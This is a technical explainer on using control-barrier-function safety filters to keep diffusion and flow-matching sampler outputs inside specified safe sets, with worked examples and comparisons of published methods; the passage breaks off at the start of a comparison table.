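# Safety filters from control theory for diffusion and flow sampling

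## What does it mean to put a safety filter on a generative sampler?

Diffusion models and flow-matching models are neural networks that turn random noise into an output. Many image generators use them, and so do some robot planners. The sampler is the procedure that starts with a list of random numbers and changes them in many small steps until they form an image or a path. Training makes the outputs resemble the training data, but it does not ensure that any single output meets a stated requirement. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an ordinary diffusion planner can produce a path that runs through a forbidden part of a maze.

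Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, handles requirements like this with tools such as the safety filter. A safety filter is a rule that leaves a system alone until its next move would break a safety condition, then changes that move as little as possible. Putting a safety filter on a sampler means applying this rule to the sampling steps. The trained model stays the same, and separate code adjusts its steps as the output forms.

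### Sampling as motion

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. A path of 100 waypoints across a floor plan is a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Sampling moves a point x from a random starting position to one that corresponds to a finished output, as sampling time s runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (output). At each position and time, the trained network gives the direction and speed of this movement, which together are called the drift, v(x, s).

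In flow matching the drift alone moves the sample:

dx/ds = v(x, s)

The usual training recipe, which Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, apply to robot paths, pairs a noise sample x₀ with a training example x₁ and draws a straight line between them. The network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from a point on that line. Many such lines pass through the same region, so what the network learns is an average of their directions. To produce an output, the computer follows the drift in steps of length Δs. The simplest scheme is the Euler method:

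xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + v(xₖ, sₖ) Δs

Its error goes to zero as the steps get smaller, as *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) explains, but other schemes often do better with the same amount of computation.

Diffusion sampling in its original form adds fresh noise along the way, which makes the equation a stochastic one:

dx = v(x, s) ds + g(s) dw

Here w is a Wiener process, the running total of many independent random jolts, and g(s) sets their strength. One step, under what numerical analysts call the Euler–Maruyama scheme, is

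xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + v(xₖ, sₖ) Δs + g(sₖ) √Δs ξₖ

where ξₖ is a new draw from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution for each coordinate. The square root is there because the variances of independent jolts add up. With it, twice as many steps of half the length produce the same total spread.

The drift of a diffusion model comes from reversing a process that gradually adds noise to data. During training, the network learns the score, ∇log p, which points toward places where the noisy data are denser. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) states that the reversed process is also a diffusion, with a term in the score added to its drift. If f is the drift of the noising process, the sampler's drift is v = g²∇log p − f. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives a version without noise, an ordinary differential equation with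 half the score term, v = ½g²∇log p − f, which produces the same distribution of samples at every moment. Diffusion and flow matching are therefore closely related, and Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, treat them as one dynamical system in which flow matching is the case g = 0.

### Safe sets and the barrier condition

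If we treat sampling as the motion of a point, a requirement on the output becomes a region where the point must end up. This region is called the safe set, and a barrier function h defines it. A point x is safe when h(x) ≥ 0 and unsafe when h(x) < 0, with h(x) = 0 on the boundary. For instance, to keep a waypoint (x, y) out of an elliptical obstacle in a maze, *AegisFlow* (Liu, Zhang and You, 2026) requires ((x − x₀)/a)² + ((y − y₀)/b)² ≥ 1, so h is the left-hand side minus one. The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h increases fastest, which here is away from the obstacle.

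A set is invariant if a system that is inside it stays inside it. To make the safe set invariant, a filter adds a correction u to the drift and chooses u so that

∇h(x) · (v(x, s) + u) ≥ −α h(x)

with α a positive constant. Leaving noise aside, the left-hand side is simply the rate at which h changes as the sample moves. On the boundary h is zero, so the condition becomes "h must not fall", and the sample can slide along the boundary or turn back but cannot cross. Further inside, h may fall, though only at a rate proportional to how much of it is left. It follows that h(x(s)) is at least h(x(0)) e^(−αs), which stays positive if it starts positive.

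Suppose a sample must not cross a wall. Let x be its distance to the wall, so that h(x) = x and ∇h = 1, and let the drift be −2 (toward the wall) and α be 1. At distance 5, the condition allows any approach speed up to 5, so the filter does nothing. At distance 1, the limit is 1, so the smallest sufficient correction is u = +1, which halves the speed. The sample then keeps slowing down as it gets closer and never reaches the wall.

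The boundary part of the argument is much older than the rest. Mitio Nagumo published it in German in 1942, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. In the form engineers use today, which appears in the survey *Control Barrier Functions* by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), the safe set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at any boundary point, provided that ∇h is not zero there. If ∇h is zero on the boundary, the condition can hold even when the sample leaves the safe set. With h(x) = x³, for example, the safe set is x ≥ 0, but the gradient is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds there for any drift, including a negative one.

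A second proviso is that Nagumo's first theorem guarantees only that some solution stays in the set. When an equation has several solutions from the same starting point, others may leave. A later theorem in the same article rules this out by limiting how much the velocity can differ between a point outside the set and the nearest point inside. Modern papers rule it out by assuming that the drift and correction are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change at a bounded rate from place to place.

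Earlier work on barrier certificates required, roughly, that h never fall anywhere. This is safe, but it forbids the system from ever moving closer to the boundary than it already is. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed the requirement to the form with −αh on the right, where αh can be replaced by any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. They also proved that, under mild conditions on the set, if any controller can keep the system safe, then h satisfies a condition of this form. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every point, some available u meets the condition.

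### What the filter does on an ordinary machine

Cruise control was one of the first uses. When the car ahead is slower than the speed the driver has set, the car can't both hold that speed and keep a safe distance. The 2016 work treats the following distance as a hard condition and the set speed as a preference, met only when the distance condition allows it. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the command that best matches the preference while meeting the condition.

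Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*) equipped an F-16 with a barrier-function filter. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, a pilot flew the aircraft toward limits on acceleration, altitude and position, sometimes deliberately trying to break them. The limits held in every test. The filter blends the pilot's command with a prepared backup manoeuvre. The pilot has full authority far from a limit, and the filter gives the backup more weight as the aircraft gets closer.

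The wall example ignored the limits on a real machine's control. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 8 metres per second squared, needs about 56 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, its position still satisfies the safety requirement, but a crash is already certain. The backward reachable set contains all such states, from which a system with limited control cannot avoid entering an unsafe region. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the states from which a system may end in failure "despite best-case efforts", allowing for the worst disturbance. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls it the fundamental problem of safety-critical control that an action can break no rule now and still make failure unavoidable later.

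A good barrier function for a car must therefore account for speed as well as distance, so that its safe set excludes states from which a crash is unavoidable. There are systematic ways to construct such a set when control is unlimited, as Singletary and colleagues note, but it is hard when control is limited. For the F-16, they get around this by repeatedly simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checking that it would still return the aircraft to a normal flying condition without crossing a limit. Reachability analysis, the general method for computing a safe set, requires a great deal of computation as dimensions are added.

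### From the robot to the sampler

The transfer is short to write down. The sample takes the place of the robot's state, the trained drift takes the place of the motion that the robot would make by itself, and u is a term that the software adds:

dx = [v(x, s) + u] ds + g(s) dw

The filter doesn't require retraining the model. It does need access to the sample and the drift at every step, so it can be used by someone who runs the model but not by someone who only sees finished outputs through a website. In an equivalent formulation, Xiao and colleagues treat the whole velocity of the sample as the control and keep it as close as possible to the velocity that the diffusion model would have produced.

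The sampler is in one respect easier to control than a car, because the correction u acts directly on every coordinate of the sample and has no physical limit on its size. A car's motor and brakes act only in certain directions, and their force changes the velocity first and the position only afterwards. If u is unlimited, a sample outside an unsafe region can always stay out, so the backward reachable set is just the unsafe region itself. But a large correction can push the sample to places where the model had no training data, and the output may then be safe but useless. If a designer caps u for that reason, reachability matters again.

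Robots also normally start in a safe state, so the filter only has to keep them there. A sampler starts from noise, which almost certainly violates any demanding specification, though a very loose one, such as one number being positive, can hold by chance. If each of 100 random waypoints independently has a 95 per cent chance of lying outside all obstacles, the chance that all 100 do is about 0.6 per cent. Invariance alone doesn't help here, because it only keeps a sample safe once it is in the safe set. The barrier condition does pull outside samples toward the safe set, which engineers value because it corrects for small modelling errors, but the pull weakens near the boundary. With α = 5, the condition still allows 0.7 per cent of the original violation to remain at the end of sampling, and without further changes it never forces the violation to zero. Filters for samplers therefore need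 an additional mechanism to bring the sample into the safe set by a deadline. One example is a constricting tube, a set that is loose enough to contain the initial noise and shrinks to the safe set by s = 1.

A robot must also be safe at every moment, but a sampler only needs its final output to be safe, because nobody uses the half-finished paths or pictures. Researchers disagree about whether to constrain those intermediate samples anyway. Yang and colleagues argue that doing so is unnecessary and harmful, because repeated pushes distort the learned motion and can leave waypoints stuck at the edge of an obstacle. They let the model produce a complete candidate path first, then apply the barrier condition in a separate correction phase. Gadginmath and colleagues do constrain every step, though to the looser tube. They reason that the model settles only coarse structure early on, so an early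 push disturbs less than a late one. Both positions can be right about their own examples, and the choice has a large effect on quality.

The remaining difference is when the noise becomes known. A gust of wind hits an aircraft after the controller has chosen its command, so the controller has to allow for gusts it cannot foresee. A diffusion sampler generates its own noise, so it can draw ξₖ, compute where the step would land, and only then choose u. Gadginmath and colleagues base their guarantee on this order, and point out that a correction based on the sample alone cannot in general match it. Flow matching has no noise to correct for at each step, because its only random draw is the starting point.

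### Two clocks

Image sampling involves only one kind of time, the sequence of denoising steps, but a robot plan also has time along its trajectory, and mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced a planner that treats the whole trajectory as a single object and removes noise from all of it at once, rather than working out a route one move at a time.

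A sampler might plan a robot's path across a room as 100 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart. Planning time is time along the path, so waypoint 40 is where the robot should be after four seconds. Sampling time, s, measures progress through the computation that generates the path, during which the robot does not move. At s = 0, all 100 waypoints are scattered at random over the floor plan. Each sampling step moves all of them, and by s = 1 they form a route.

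Papers use separate indices for sampling time and planning time. Xiao and colleagues write the sampling step as a superscript and the planning step as a subscript, while *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a safety filter for diffusion-based trajectory planners, uses one letter for rollout time and another for diffusion time. A barrier condition applied in planning time makes a moving robot brake or swerve, whereas one applied in sampling time might move waypoint 40 out of a table while the robot stands still.

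A guarantee on the sampling clock therefore ensures only that the finished waypoints lie in the safe set. The straight line between two safe waypoints may still pass through a corner of the table, or the waypoints may be too far apart for the robot to travel between them in a tenth of a second. Xiao and colleagues accept this and leave the motion between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions, which work in planning time.

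*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow whose sampling time is the same as the robot's execution time, so each sampling step produces the next reference state and the robot then moves toward it. An ordinary planner with H waypoints and K sampling steps goes through H × K intermediate states for each plan, and a filter on all of them has to solve a small optimisation problem for each one. With 100 waypoints and 50 steps, that is 5,000 problems. The streaming planner needs one per executed step, or 100 in all. Its filter also acts on the robot's actual control input, which makes it much closer to a conventional safety filter than the others are.

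### A short history

Ames and colleagues used quadratic programs to make barrier functions practical for cars and robots, in a 2016 preprint published in a journal in 2017. Separately, researchers described generative sampling with differential equations in 2020 and used diffusion to plan trajectories in 2022. *SafeDiffuser* combined the two lines of work in 2023 by moving the barrier condition from planning time to sampling time, with tests on mazes, legged robots and manipulation. *SafeFlowMatcher* extended the idea to flow matching in 2025. In 2026, Gadginmath and colleagues applied a barrier filter to image generation as well as to physical trajectories and robot policies. In October of that year, Liu and colleagues criticised the smallest-correction rule as myopic, because it considers only the next step and tends to leave samples close to the boundary. They propose optimising the correction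 over the whole of sampling.

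## How does a barrier function correct one sampling step?

At every sampling step, the filter computes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. As an optimisation problem, this is

minimise ‖u‖² subject to ∇h · (v + u) ≥ −αh

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The safe set can have any curved shape, but at the sample's current position h is just a number and ∇h a list of numbers, so the condition is linear in u. A problem with a squared length to minimise and linear conditions to meet is a quadratic program, and standard software solves it quickly.

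### The smallest correction

Rearranging the condition gives ∇h · u ≥ q, where q = −αh − ∇h · v. The shortfall q is the amount by which the drift alone misses the required rate of change of h. If q is zero or negative, the drift already satisfies the condition and u = 0.

If q is positive, we can split u into a part along ∇h and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes u longer but adds nothing to ∇h · u, so the smallest correction doesn't have one. That leaves u = c∇h for some number c, and the condition becomes c‖∇h‖² ≥ q. The smallest c that works is q/‖∇h‖², which gives

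u* = max(0, −αh − ∇h · v) ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

The maximum sets the correction to zero when none is needed. The correction points along the gradient, the direction in which h increases fastest. Dividing by ‖∇h‖² makes the correction smaller where h is steep, because a small push there changes h a lot. Gadginmath and colleagues give this closed form, which lets a filter with a single condition run without optimisation software.

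Take a circular obstacle of radius 1 centred at the origin, with h = ‖x‖² − 1. The sample is at x = (1.1, 0), just to the right of the obstacle, and the drift is v = (−1, 0.5), which points into it. With α = 1:

- h = 1.21 − 1 = 0.21 and ∇h = 2x = (2.2, 0)
- ∇h · v = −2.2, so the drift would make h fall at a rate of 2.2, while the condition allows 0.21
- q = 2.2 − 0.21 = 1.99
- u* = 1.99 × (2.2, 0) / 4.84 ≈ (0.905, 0)

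The corrected drift is about (−0.095, 0.5). The filter removes most of the movement toward the obstacle and none of the movement along it, so the sample slides upward around the edge. If the uncorrected drift stayed the same, it would point away from the obstacle once the sample had moved about 63 degrees around it, and the filter would then do nothing.

The gain α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 0.5, the value Gadginmath and colleagues use in their experiments, the correction in this example grows to 0.952. With α = 5 it shrinks to 0.523. When α is above about 10.5, the correction is zero because the condition allows the full approach speed at this distance. A high gain therefore delays the correction but slows the sample more sharply near the boundary, which leaves less room for error when the sampler takes large steps.

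The correction acts only along ∇h, so it never steers the sample sideways. If the drift in the example were (−1, 0), aimed straight at the centre, the corrected drift would be (−0.095, 0), and the sample would move slowly toward the boundary and stall there. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap.

The correction also depends on which h the designer picks, even for the same safe set. *ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the signed distance to the boundary, which for this obstacle is h = ‖x‖ − 1. Its gradient always has length 1, so the division has no effect and the correction is the shortfall times the gradient. In the example, the correction is (0.9, 0), slightly smaller than before. The two corrections differ much more near the centre of the obstacle.

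### Several conditions at once

Most specifications contain more than one requirement. *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe set as an intersection, so a waypoint must satisfy every barrier function. It adds one linear inequality to the program for each pair of waypoint and barrier. A path of 100 waypoints among three obstacles, with one barrier per obstacle, gives 300 inequalities.

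If we compute a correction for each inequality separately, their sum may not satisfy all the inequalities. Suppose one obstacle requires u · (1, 0) ≥ 1 and another requires u · (−0.6, 0.8) ≥ 0. The smallest correction that satisfies the first inequality is u = (1, 0), which violates the second by 0.6. The second needs no correction by itself, so the sum is still (1, 0). The quadratic program enforces both inequalities together and returns (1, 0.75).

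The large program often splits into small ones, because the squared length of the whole correction is the sum of the squared lengths of the waypoints' corrections, and an obstacle condition involves only one waypoint. The 100 waypoints therefore give 100 separate problems with two unknowns each, and solving them separately gives the same answer as solving one problem with 200 unknowns. It also takes much less computation, since the computation needed for a general quadratic program grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, as Xiao and colleagues note.

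The same thing happens with pixels. In one experiment, Gadginmath and colleagues require a patch of 50 by 70 pixels in a generated bedroom picture to match a photograph of a window. Each pixel has its own barrier function,

h = e − m‖c − c*‖²

where c is the pixel's colour, c* the colour in the photograph, e a tolerance, and m a weight that fades to zero at the edge of the patch. This gives 3,500 problems with three unknowns, one for each colour channel. The other 62,036 pixels receive no correction. They adapt to the window only because the network takes the corrected patch as part of its input at the next step.

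Some requirements involve several coordinates at once. The same researchers limit the average jerkiness of a robot's plan of 16 waypoints with a single barrier function. The closed form still applies because there is only one inequality, but the correction spreads over the whole plan. The problem is harder when many inequalities share unknowns. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (Kurtz and Davydov, 2026) generates the control points of a smooth curve and checks for collisions at 90 places along it. Each place depends on several control points, so the program can't be solved separately for each control point.

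Another option is to merge the conditions before writing the program. For circular obstacles with centres cⱼ and radii rⱼ, Huang and colleagues take the smallest of the signed distances,

h(x) = minⱼ (‖x − cⱼ‖ − rⱼ)

which is positive only when x is outside every obstacle. Each waypoint then has one inequality and a closed-form correction, with the gradient taken from the nearest obstacle. If two obstacles are equally near, h has a kink and no single gradient, and the designer has to pick one of them or smooth the function.

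### A choice between allowed regions

A specification can also offer alternatives, such as "the patch must match window A or window B". The safe set is then a union, and its barrier function is the larger of h_A and h_B. It is not convex, because a blend of two acceptable windows may match neither. The maximum has a kink where h_A = h_B, and near it the correction could flip between the two windows from one step to the next. Gadginmath and colleagues replace it with a smoothed maximum:

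h_β = (1/β) log(exp(βh_A) + exp(βh_B))

The combined barrier function's gradient is a weighted average of ∇h_A and ∇h_B, with most of the weight on the gradient for whichever condition is closer to being satisfied. With h_A = −0.2, h_B = −0.5 and β = 10, window A gets 95 per cent of the weight. In the experiment, the weights settled on one window within the first few sampling steps, and different random starts led to different windows. The program stays simple because each step includes only the linear condition from the current weights.

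Smoothing always makes h_β larger than the true maximum, by up to (log 2)/β, or about 0.07 when β = 10. If h_A and h_B are both −0.05, then h_β is about +0.02, and the filter treats the sample as safe even though it matches neither window closely enough. Subtracting (log 2)/β from h_β removes this error and makes the specification slightly stricter.

### When no correction exists

If a sample satisfies every condition, a valid correction always exists, because u = −v stops the sample and reduces the barrier condition to 0 ≥ −αh, which is true whenever h ≥ 0. But samplers start from noise, usually outside the safe set, where the program can have no solution.

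At the centre of the circular obstacle, h = −1 and ∇h = 0. The condition then requires 0 ≥ α, which no u can satisfy, even though moving in any direction would lead out of the obstacle. Near the centre, a correction exists but is very large. With no drift and α = 1, its length is about 5 at a distance of 0.1 from the centre, 50 at 0.01 and 500 at 0.001. With sampling steps of length 0.01, a correction of length 500 would move the sample five obstacle radii in one step.

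If the starting noise is a standard Gaussian centred on the obstacle, a single waypoint has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting within 0.1 of the centre. In a path of 100 waypoints, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one starts that close.

The signed distance mostly avoids the problem. At a distance of 0.01 from the centre, it gives a correction of 0.99 instead of 50. It has no gradient at the centre, but every direction from there is a shortest way out, so the software can pick any of them. Huang and colleagues point out that a single condition of this kind can always be met wherever the signed distance is differentiable. A zero gradient is also harmless inside the safe set. The pixel barrier's gradient is zero where the colour matches perfectly, but h is positive there, so the basic condition holds without any correction.

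With several conditions, the program can have no solution even when every gradient is nonzero. Suppose two obstacles of radius 1 have centres at (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), and the sample is at the origin, inside both. The upper obstacle's gradient points straight down and the lower one's points straight up. With α = 1 and h = ‖x − c‖² − 1 for each obstacle, the sample would have to move both down and up at a speed of at least 0.225, which is impossible. It could escape by moving 0.6 to the left or right, but neither gradient has a sideways component, so sideways motion does not help satisfy either linear condition.

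Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, covers both kinds of failure. If all conditions use the same α, the program has no solution exactly when some set of nonnegative weights makes the weighted sum of the gradients zero and the weighted sum of the h values negative. Unequal gains can create further conflicts. Dai and colleagues use a fixed gain for conditions that a waypoint already meets and a rising gain for those it violates, to force the waypoint to meet them by the end of sampling. A waypoint inside one obstacle and facing another may then have to leave the first faster than it is allowed to approach the second.

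### Slack variables

The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra unknown r that lets the filter break the condition at a price. In a version that Xiao and colleagues introduced to get samples out of local traps, the program becomes

minimise ‖u‖² + r² subject to ∇h · (v + u) + w r ≥ −αh

The weight w sets how cheap it is to break the condition, and w = 0 restores the original program. For one condition, the same derivation as before gives

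u* = max(0, −αh − ∇h · v) ∇h / (‖∇h‖² + w²)

The only change is the w² in the denominator. When w is positive, the program has a solution everywhere, and the correction can't grow without bound where the gradient is small. But at the centre of the obstacle the solution is u = 0, so the correction doesn't help move the sample out.

The slack also weakens the correction where the original formula worked well. In the obstacle example, setting w = 1 reduces the correction from 0.905 to 0.75, so the sample approaches the obstacle at a speed of 0.25 instead of 0.095. If the sample is on the boundary at (1, 0) with the same drift, the correction is 0.8, but stopping the inward movement takes 1. The sample therefore enters the obstacle, so the filter no longer guarantees safety.

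Xiao and colleagues try to recover the safety guarantee by reducing the relaxation weight w to zero during sampling, then running extra steps with the hard condition. A waypoint can pass through an obstacle early in sampling but must leave it later. This method works only if the optimization problem with the hard condition has a solution in those last steps, and small gradients become a problem again as w shrinks.

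*Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) explains that *SafeFlowMatcher* also has a slack term in its correction phase. When Huang and colleagues tested *SafeFlowMatcher* on a simulated one-legged robot with a height limit, its plans still violated the limit by an average of 0.04 on their scale. They attribute this to the slack. Their own method competes with *SafeFlowMatcher*, but their explanation is consistent with the formula.

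Kurtz and Davydov found that the hard program became infeasible at some point in every example, so they used a relaxed version throughout. Some of the resulting paths hit obstacles, and some runs ended in numerical errors. The infeasibility is puzzling in one example, which only requires a point to lie in the right half of a plane. With a single condition and a gradient that is never zero, the closed form always gives a correction. The cause may be numerical, since the method they were reproducing uses a gain that grows without limit toward the end of sampling.

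### The procedure

The complete filter, for a sampler that takes K steps of length Δs = 1/K, runs as follows:

1. Draw the starting sample x₀ from the noise distribution.
2. At step k, run the network once to get the drift v(xₖ, sₖ). If the sampler adds noise, draw ξₖ now and add g(sₖ)ξₖ/√Δs to v, so that v describes the whole movement of the step.
3. Compute hⱼ(xₖ) and ∇hⱼ(xₖ) for every condition j.
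4. Compute each shortfall, qⱼ = −αhⱼ − ∇hⱼ · v. If none is positive, set u = 0 and go to step 6.
5. Group together the conditions that share unknowns. Use the closed form for a group with one condition, and solve a small quadratic program for a group with several. If a program has no solution, add a slack variable and record that the step broke its condition.
6. Move the sample: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (v + u)Δs.
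7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until s = 1, then evaluate every hⱼ on the finished output and reject it if any is negative.

The check in step 7 isn't part of the published algorithms, but it takes almost no compute and catches failures caused by slack. Steps 2 to 6 use a fixed safe set, so they don't by themselves ensure that the sample reaches the set by s = 1.

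## How can a sample that starts as noise reach the safe set before sampling ends?

A fixed gain never quite brings an unsafe sample into the safe set. To compare it with the alternatives, take h(x) = x, so that the safe set is x ≥ 0 and the gradient is 1 everywhere, and start at x = −4 with no drift. The correction u is then simply the speed at which the filter pushes the sample. The smallest correction that satisfies the basic condition is u = −αh, which gives

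h(s) = −4e^(−αs)

With α = 5, the violation halves every 0.139 units of sampling time, and a violation of 0.027 remains at s = 1. Raising α to 10 cuts the remaining violation to 0.0002.

Control engineers define two stronger properties. A system with finite-time convergence reaches the target set after a finite time that may depend on where it started. A system with prescribed-time convergence reaches it by a deadline the designer chose, regardless of where it started. A sampler has to reach the safe set by s = 1 from whatever noise it draws, and researchers have found four ways to do this.

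### Aiming past the boundary

In the 2023 preprint of *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao and colleagues defined finite-time diffusion invariance, which holds if every waypoint satisfies the specification from some sampling step onward. Their basic method, the robust-safe diffuser, uses a fixed gain. For a waypoint that starts outside the safe set, the proof derives the exponential decay above and then relies on the sampler's noise. Once the waypoint is close to the boundary, each random jump has some probability p of carrying it across, so at least one of j remaining jumps does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^j. The theorem therefore guarantees safety "with almost probability 1".

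This argument has several weaknesses. It assumes p is the same at every step, although the noise in a diffusion sampler usually fades toward the end. It doesn't apply to flow matching, which has no noise after the starting point. Also, every waypoint has to jump into the safe set. If p is 0.5 and ten steps remain, a given waypoint fails in about one run in a thousand, but with 100 independent waypoints near the boundary, at least one fails in about 9 per cent of runs.

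The version that Xiao and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 no longer depends on chance. It aims for a margin γ inside the safe set:

∇h · (v + u) ≥ −α(h − γ)

The sample now decays toward h = γ and crosses h = 0 on the way. In the example,

h(s) = γ − (γ + 4)e^(−αs)

which is at least zero at s = 1 if γ ≥ 4/(e^α − 1). With α = 5, a margin of 0.028 is enough, and a margin of 0.1 brings the sample to the boundary at s = 0.74. The repair probably mattered more for the theorem than for the maze plans. The worst value of h in the preprint's maze tests was about −0.0000005, which is small enough to be a rounding error, as the researchers suggested.

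The filter makes its largest corrections at the start. With γ = 0.1, it pushes at a speed of 20.5 at s = 0 and 0.23 at s = 0.9. The margin γ also has to cover the waypoint with the worst starting violation and fit inside the safe set. For example, the value of a barrier function that requires a pixel to match a given colour can't exceed its tolerance. If γ is larger than that tolerance, no image reaches the margin, and at a perfect match the gradient is zero, so the program has no solution.

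*MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues) extends the construction to several agents that plan together, whose joint safe set is the intersection of individual safe sets.

### A gain that rises toward the deadline

*Safe Flow Matching* keeps the target at h = 0 and raises the gain during sampling. If φ(s) is the gain for a violated condition, the example becomes

h(s) = −4 exp(−∫φ)

where the integral runs from 0 to s. The violation reaches zero at s = 1 only if the integral is infinite there. Dai and colleagues therefore require two things of φ: it must grow without bound as s approaches 1, and its integral must be infinite. The growth alone isn't enough. The gain 1/√(1 − s) grows without bound, but its integral is 2, so a violation of 0.54 remains. A simple gain that meets both requirements is c/(1 − s), which gives

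h(s) = −4(1 − s)^c

The sample arrives exactly at the deadline, and it would do so from any other starting violation, so this is prescribed-time convergence.

An infinite gain does not always produce an infinite correction. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, object to prescribed-time methods, arguing that their control effort diverges near the deadline. In the example, the correction diverges only when c is below 1. It equals 4c(1 − s)^(c−1), which stays at 4 when c = 1 and falls from 8 to zero when c = 2, because the violation shrinks at least as fast as the gain grows.

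The objection is stronger when an unexpected violation remains late in sampling. At s = 0.99 with c = 2, the gain is 200. The filter should by then be correcting the sample at a speed of 0.08, but if numerical error has left a violation of 0.1, it corrects at a speed of 20.

Dai and colleagues' safety theorem is weaker than it looks. It states that the finished path is safe if h is a valid "flow matching barrier function", but their definition of that term already requires h ≥ 0 at s = 1. The safety guarantee actually comes from the infinite integral, which brings the violation to zero as long as the program has a solution at every moment and the sample settles to a limit as s approaches 1.

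Dai and colleagues also write that earlier work overlooked the fact that sampling starts outside the safe set, and they wrongly include *SafeDiffuser* in this criticism. The 2023 preprint states that the initial noise is highly likely to violate the specification, defines its invariance property for that reason, and treats the unsafe start as a separate case in its proof. Dai and colleagues could fairly have said that the preprint's basic method guarantees only an approximate arrival, but they cite the 2025 version, in which the margin had already fixed this. Gadginmath and colleagues write that both *SafeDiffuser* and *Safe Flow Matching* use gains that blow up, but the *SafeDiffuser* theorems use a constant gain or a moving boundary.

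### A gain that rises as the violation shrinks

*SafeFlowMatcher* ties the gain to the violation instead of the clock. Its condition, without slack, is

∇h · (v + u) ≥ −ε sgn(h − δ) |h − δ|^ρ

where sgn is the sign of a number, ε sets the overall strength, δ is a small margin and ρ lies between 0 and 1. *Latent Barrier Steering* contains the same kind of fractional power for states that may start outside the safe set.

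Set δ = 0, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 8. The correction in the example is then 8√|h|, which is 16 at the start, 8 when the violation has fallen to 1, and 0.8 when it has fallen to 0.01. Relative to the violation, the push gets stronger, from 4 times its size to 80 times. The solution is

h(s) = −4(1 − 2s)²

and the sample reaches the boundary at s = 0.5. The first halving of the violation takes 0.146 units of time, and each later one takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many halvings therefore fit into half a unit.

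A Lipschitz continuous rule that depends only on h and stops pushing at h = 0 can't bring an unsafe sample into the safe set before sampling ends, because it can't shrink the violation faster than exponentially. The fractional power avoids this limit because its slope is infinite at the boundary. With finite steps, that slope also makes the rule sensitive to small errors near the boundary.

In general the arrival time is at most

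(δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ))

where b is the starting value of h. It therefore depends on the start. With the same settings, a sample that starts at −16 arrives at s = 1, and one that starts at −25 would need until 1.25. Gaussian noise has no largest possible value, so if h is unbounded below, no single ε works for every draw. Software can get around this by evaluating h on the actual starting sample and choosing ε to suit.

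Yang and colleagues also allow slack early on, so the arrival time is counted from t_w, when the slack ends, and b is measured then too. Their published maze settings don't guarantee arrival in time. With ε = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees that a waypoint at h = −1 arrives within about 20 time units of t_w, but the whole correction lasts 1 unit. Their maze plans still ended in the safe set, so either the code measures time on a different scale or something other than this bound explains the result.

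### A boundary that moves

The constricting tube is the set h + r ≥ 0, where r(s) is a relaxation that starts at 4 in the example and falls to zero by s = 1. The filter enforces the usual condition on h + r:

∇h · (v + u) + dr/ds ≥ −α(h + r)

Since r is falling, dr/ds is negative, and a sample on the edge of the tube has to move inward at least as fast as the edge does. The proof needs no separate convergence argument, because the sample starts in the tube, invariance keeps it there, and the tube is the safe set at s = 1. For a sampler with finite steps, Gadginmath and colleagues prove the same result by induction. If each step keeps h + r at or above (1 − αΔs) times its previous value, and αΔs is at most 1, then h + r never becomes negative.

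The 2023 *SafeDiffuser* preprint used a constricting tube before the idea had that name. Its time-varying diffuser requires h − σ(s) ≥ 0, where σ starts at or below the initial value of h and ends at zero. This is a constricting tube with r = −σ. The theorem for this diffuser doesn't qualify its guarantee with "almost", so even the preprint contained one method with an exact guarantee in continuous time.

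Gadginmath and colleagues suggest three schedules, which in the example are:

- linear, r = 4(1 − s)
- exponential, r = 4(e^(λ(1−s)) − 1)/(e^λ − 1)
- polynomial, r = 4(1 − s)^p

The linear schedule tightens at a constant rate, and the exponential one tightens fastest at the start. The polynomial schedule also tightens fastest at the start when p > 1, although both papers describe it as leaving most of the tightening until late. Its rate is 4p(1 − s)^(p−1), which for p = 2 falls from 8 to zero. Values of p below 1 do postpone the tightening, but the rate is then infinite at s = 1, which violates the requirement that r be smooth. The schedule r = 4(1 − s²) postpones the tightening with a finite rate, which rises from zero to 8.

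The polynomial tube and the gain c/(1 − s) give the same path when p = c and only the filter moves the sample. The table below compares the designs on the example, where the filter's correction equals the sample's speed.

| Rule | h at s = 0.5 | Reaches h = 0 at | Correction at s = 0 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
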